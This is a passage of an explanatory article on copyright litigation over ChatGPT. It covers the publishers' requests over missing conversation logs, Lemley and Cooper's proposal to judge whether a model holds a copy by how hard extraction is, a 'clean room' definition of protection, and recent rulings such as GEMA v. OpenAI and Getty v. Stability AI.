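The publishers' strongest answer may come from Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project that they say began before ChatGPT's launch. By their account, its staff built tools to search the training data for the publishers' work, removed personal details from tens of millions of conversations, and tested for regurgitation. OpenAI had meanwhile told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The public version of the motion redacts most of the test results. If those results showed frequent copying, they would be much better evidence than a complaint about missing logs.

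The publishers ask Stein to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. He could impose this finding as a penalty for OpenAI's conduct. It would bind the jury, but it wouldn't measure how often ChatGPT had copied an article, and the publishers offer no competing rate.

### Conversations from before the filter

*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the 88 million pre-filter conversations Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026 had only recently come to light. The number matches the combined size of two collections in the publishers' July motion, one of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had assembled by June 2023 and another of 10 million.

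OpenAI had called these collections "non-representative" and incomplete. It also said they were not a new source, because they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample. Both could be true, since a selection from the same logs can still be biased. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either produced it without realising or buried it among other files.

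Copies of books appear to have been no more common before the filter than after it. The book authors found 31 copies in 108 million conversations, a total that equals the 88 million earlier conversations plus the 20 million in the sample. Even if all 31 came from the earlier conversations, the rate there would be only one in 2.8 million. OpenAI's expert found copies of the same books in one of every 1.4 million conversations in the 20 million sample.

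This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that regurgitation was always rare, but the comparison has weaknesses. The two sides may have counted copies differently, and the earliest conversations came from older models that might have memorised less. The results for the books may also not apply to news articles.

### A legal test based on ease of extraction

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that whether an American court finds a copy of a work inside a model will probably depend on how much effort the extraction took. Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented the defendants in several AI cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper is the computer scientist behind many of the extraction studies described earlier.

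Under the Copyright Act, an object is a copy only if a work is "fixed" in it in a lasting form. Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, the Act's definition of "fixed" covers only objects made "by or under the authority of the author", so an infringing copy could never exist. Courts have ignored this problem, but it means the wording alone can't settle whether a model is a copy.

Older technologies give only partial guidance. A compressed music file loses some detail but plays the same song every time, so people readily accept that it contains the song. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as a player reaches them, and Lemley and Cooper expect a court to say that a planet isn't fixed in the game before then. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types in the play.

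A language model can resemble any of these, depending on the work. With the right software, Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel every time, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model. *Sandman Slim* is at the other extreme, since the same model wrote a different story when given the novel's opening sentences. It named the hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, but reproduced none of the book's later text. Lemley and Cooper see no copy of that novel in the model in any meaningful legal sense.

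The difficult cases are works that can be extracted only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a copied passage appears in one of 1,000 outputs. The model composed the other 999 when someone prompted it, so they were not stored in it beforehand. If being able to generate a text meant storing a copy of it, a model small enough to run in one data centre would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the copied passage is probably not a stored copy either, because the model has the ingredients and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

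Lemley and Cooper recognise the weakness in this argument. The copied passage may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of around one in 100 million. In another 1,000 attempts, the copied passage would probably appear again and the others would not. The weights must therefore encode something about that passage that they don't encode about the rest. Lemley and Cooper accept that the model has memorised the passage in the technical sense, but doubt that a court would call it a copy. In an earlier essay, Cooper and Grimmelmann compared such a model to an unreliable jukebox and argued more firmly that it contains a copy.

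The number of attempts also depends on the software. Beam search keeps several promising continuations going at once and returns the most probable one it finds. A passage with a probability of 0.1% can be the most probable continuation, because the remaining 99.9% is divided among a huge number of alternatives. Random sampling would take about 1,000 attempts on average to produce this passage, while beam search might return it on the first. Lemley and Cooper count such a passage as easy to extract, and call a work difficult to extract only if beam search also fails to recover it.

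A court that adopted Lemley and Cooper's test would have to decide whose effort counts. A researcher with the weights can choose beam search, but a ChatGPT user can't. Lemley and Cooper apply the test to the model and consider refusals and filters later, when asking whether the copy is too trivial to matter. GPT-4 could then contain a copy of a news article even though almost no customer could obtain it.

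By OpenAI's figures, its critics got nothing from at least 97.4% of the works, so most of the publishers' articles would probably fail the test. An article that yields a long passage from a short opening could still pass, however many others yielded nothing.

### Why Lemley and Cooper dislike their own answer

Lemley and Cooper are predicting how courts will apply current law, and they think the result would be bad policy. A model could infringe copyright even if nobody prompted it for the memorised text. Developers who release their weights would be more exposed than OpenAI, because every download would create another infringing copy, while OpenAI's copies stay inside the company. Lemley and Cooper see no reason to treat open models as more harmful for that reason.

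New research could also change the answer. If a new method made extraction easier, a model that had seemed lawful could turn out to contain a copy, even though its weights had not changed. A developer could not easily find this out in advance. Cooper and colleagues spent over a year of processor time testing about 0.1% of the Books3 collection on Llama models, and at that rate the whole collection would take more than 1,000 years of processor time. A large company could divide the work among thousands of processors, but Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data.

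A developer who discovered that a model contained a work could not easily remove it because, according to Lemley and Cooper, removing information from a trained model is very difficult and can damage its other abilities. They also think courts have good reasons not to order a model destroyed.

They would prefer a rule about what a model outputs. Congress could write one by deleting the word "reproduced" from the definition of a fixed work, so that only copies that reach people would count. But they worry that industry lobbying would make a revised Copyright Act worse.

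Courts could do some of this without Congress. Some have held that a streaming service does not make a copy when it stores a few seconds of video before sending it on, and a judge could extend this reasoning to text that a model stores but never outputs. The comparison is weak, because a model's weights can last for years. A judge could also call an inaccessible copy trivial, as courts have done with artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film, but Lemley and Cooper cite an empirical study that found this defence usually fails. A court might instead hold that the copy in the model is fair use, for the same reasons as the training.

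### What the user brings to the model

Counting attempts is only one way to measure effort. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a definition of copyright protection based on what would have happened in a "clean room", where the model had not learned from the work. A training method meets the definition if

whenever P(copy in the clean room) ≤ β, then P(copy in the real world) ≤ κ,

where β and κ are small probabilities that someone chooses in advance. The condition must hold for every user.

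Someone who pastes in a whole article and asks for it back would get a copy both from the actual model and in the clean room, so the definition doesn't protect that person. If someone pastes in only the first paragraph and asks for the rest, they would get almost none of the real text in the clean room, so the method has failed if the actual model returns it. Thousands of attempts would hardly change this, because a model that had never learned from the article would still be extremely unlikely to produce it.

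This definition separates the user's contribution from the model's better than a count of prompts does. It also fits the argument that extraction reveals text already encoded in the weights. But it can't be used to rebut OpenAI's argument about ordinary use, since a single user whom nobody else imitates could cause a training method to fail.

How much that single user matters depends on the harm. Carlini (2025), who led the GPT-2 study, worries that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both for and against infringement, when he wrote them with privacy and security in mind. His example is a hospital that releases a model trained on patient data. An attacker who recovers one patient's record has harmed that patient, even if it took 10,000 attempts. A newspaper loses little if one researcher needs 10,000 attempts to extract an article he already has, and much more if thousands of readers can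 get it with one prompt.

### The rulings so far

According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of a work it has memorised. The closest ruling in a language-model case is *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which the Munich court held on 11 November 2025 that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics. The decision is under appeal. Outputs from simple prompts were enough for the court, so we don't know how it would have ruled on lyrics that took thousands of attempts to extract. Lemley and Cooper are writing about American law, but their test would probably give the same result for text this easy to extract.

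An English court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Lemley and Cooper note that this case involved a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict on memorised text.

In California, the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found in 2025 that training on books was fair use. Lemley and Cooper say the *Kadrey* court emphasised that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Other plaintiffs with better evidence might get a different result. Extraction evidence would not have helped all of the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* equally, since Llama 3.1 70B yields almost nothing from Kadrey's own *Sandman Slim*.

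Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid having to prove what a model contains by arguing that it infringes simply because it trained on their work. The *Kadrey* court dismissed one version of this claim in 2023, calling it "nonsensical". American courts generally require substantial similarity between the original and the allegedly infringing work. Anyone trying to prove that a model is an infringing copy therefore has to show what it contains, and extraction is the most direct way to do that, so it is hard to dismiss an extraction merely because it took effort.

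The effort matters more to fair use, where the effect on the market is one of the factors. According to PayAuthors, the news publishers argued in October 2026 that OpenAI and Microsoft bear the burden of proof on market harm. If Stein agrees, gaps in the conversation logs will hurt OpenAI, because it will have to show that ChatGPT does little harm. If he places the burden on the publishers, they will need better evidence of substitution than 24 mostly short passages. Stein had not ruled on summary judgment as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).
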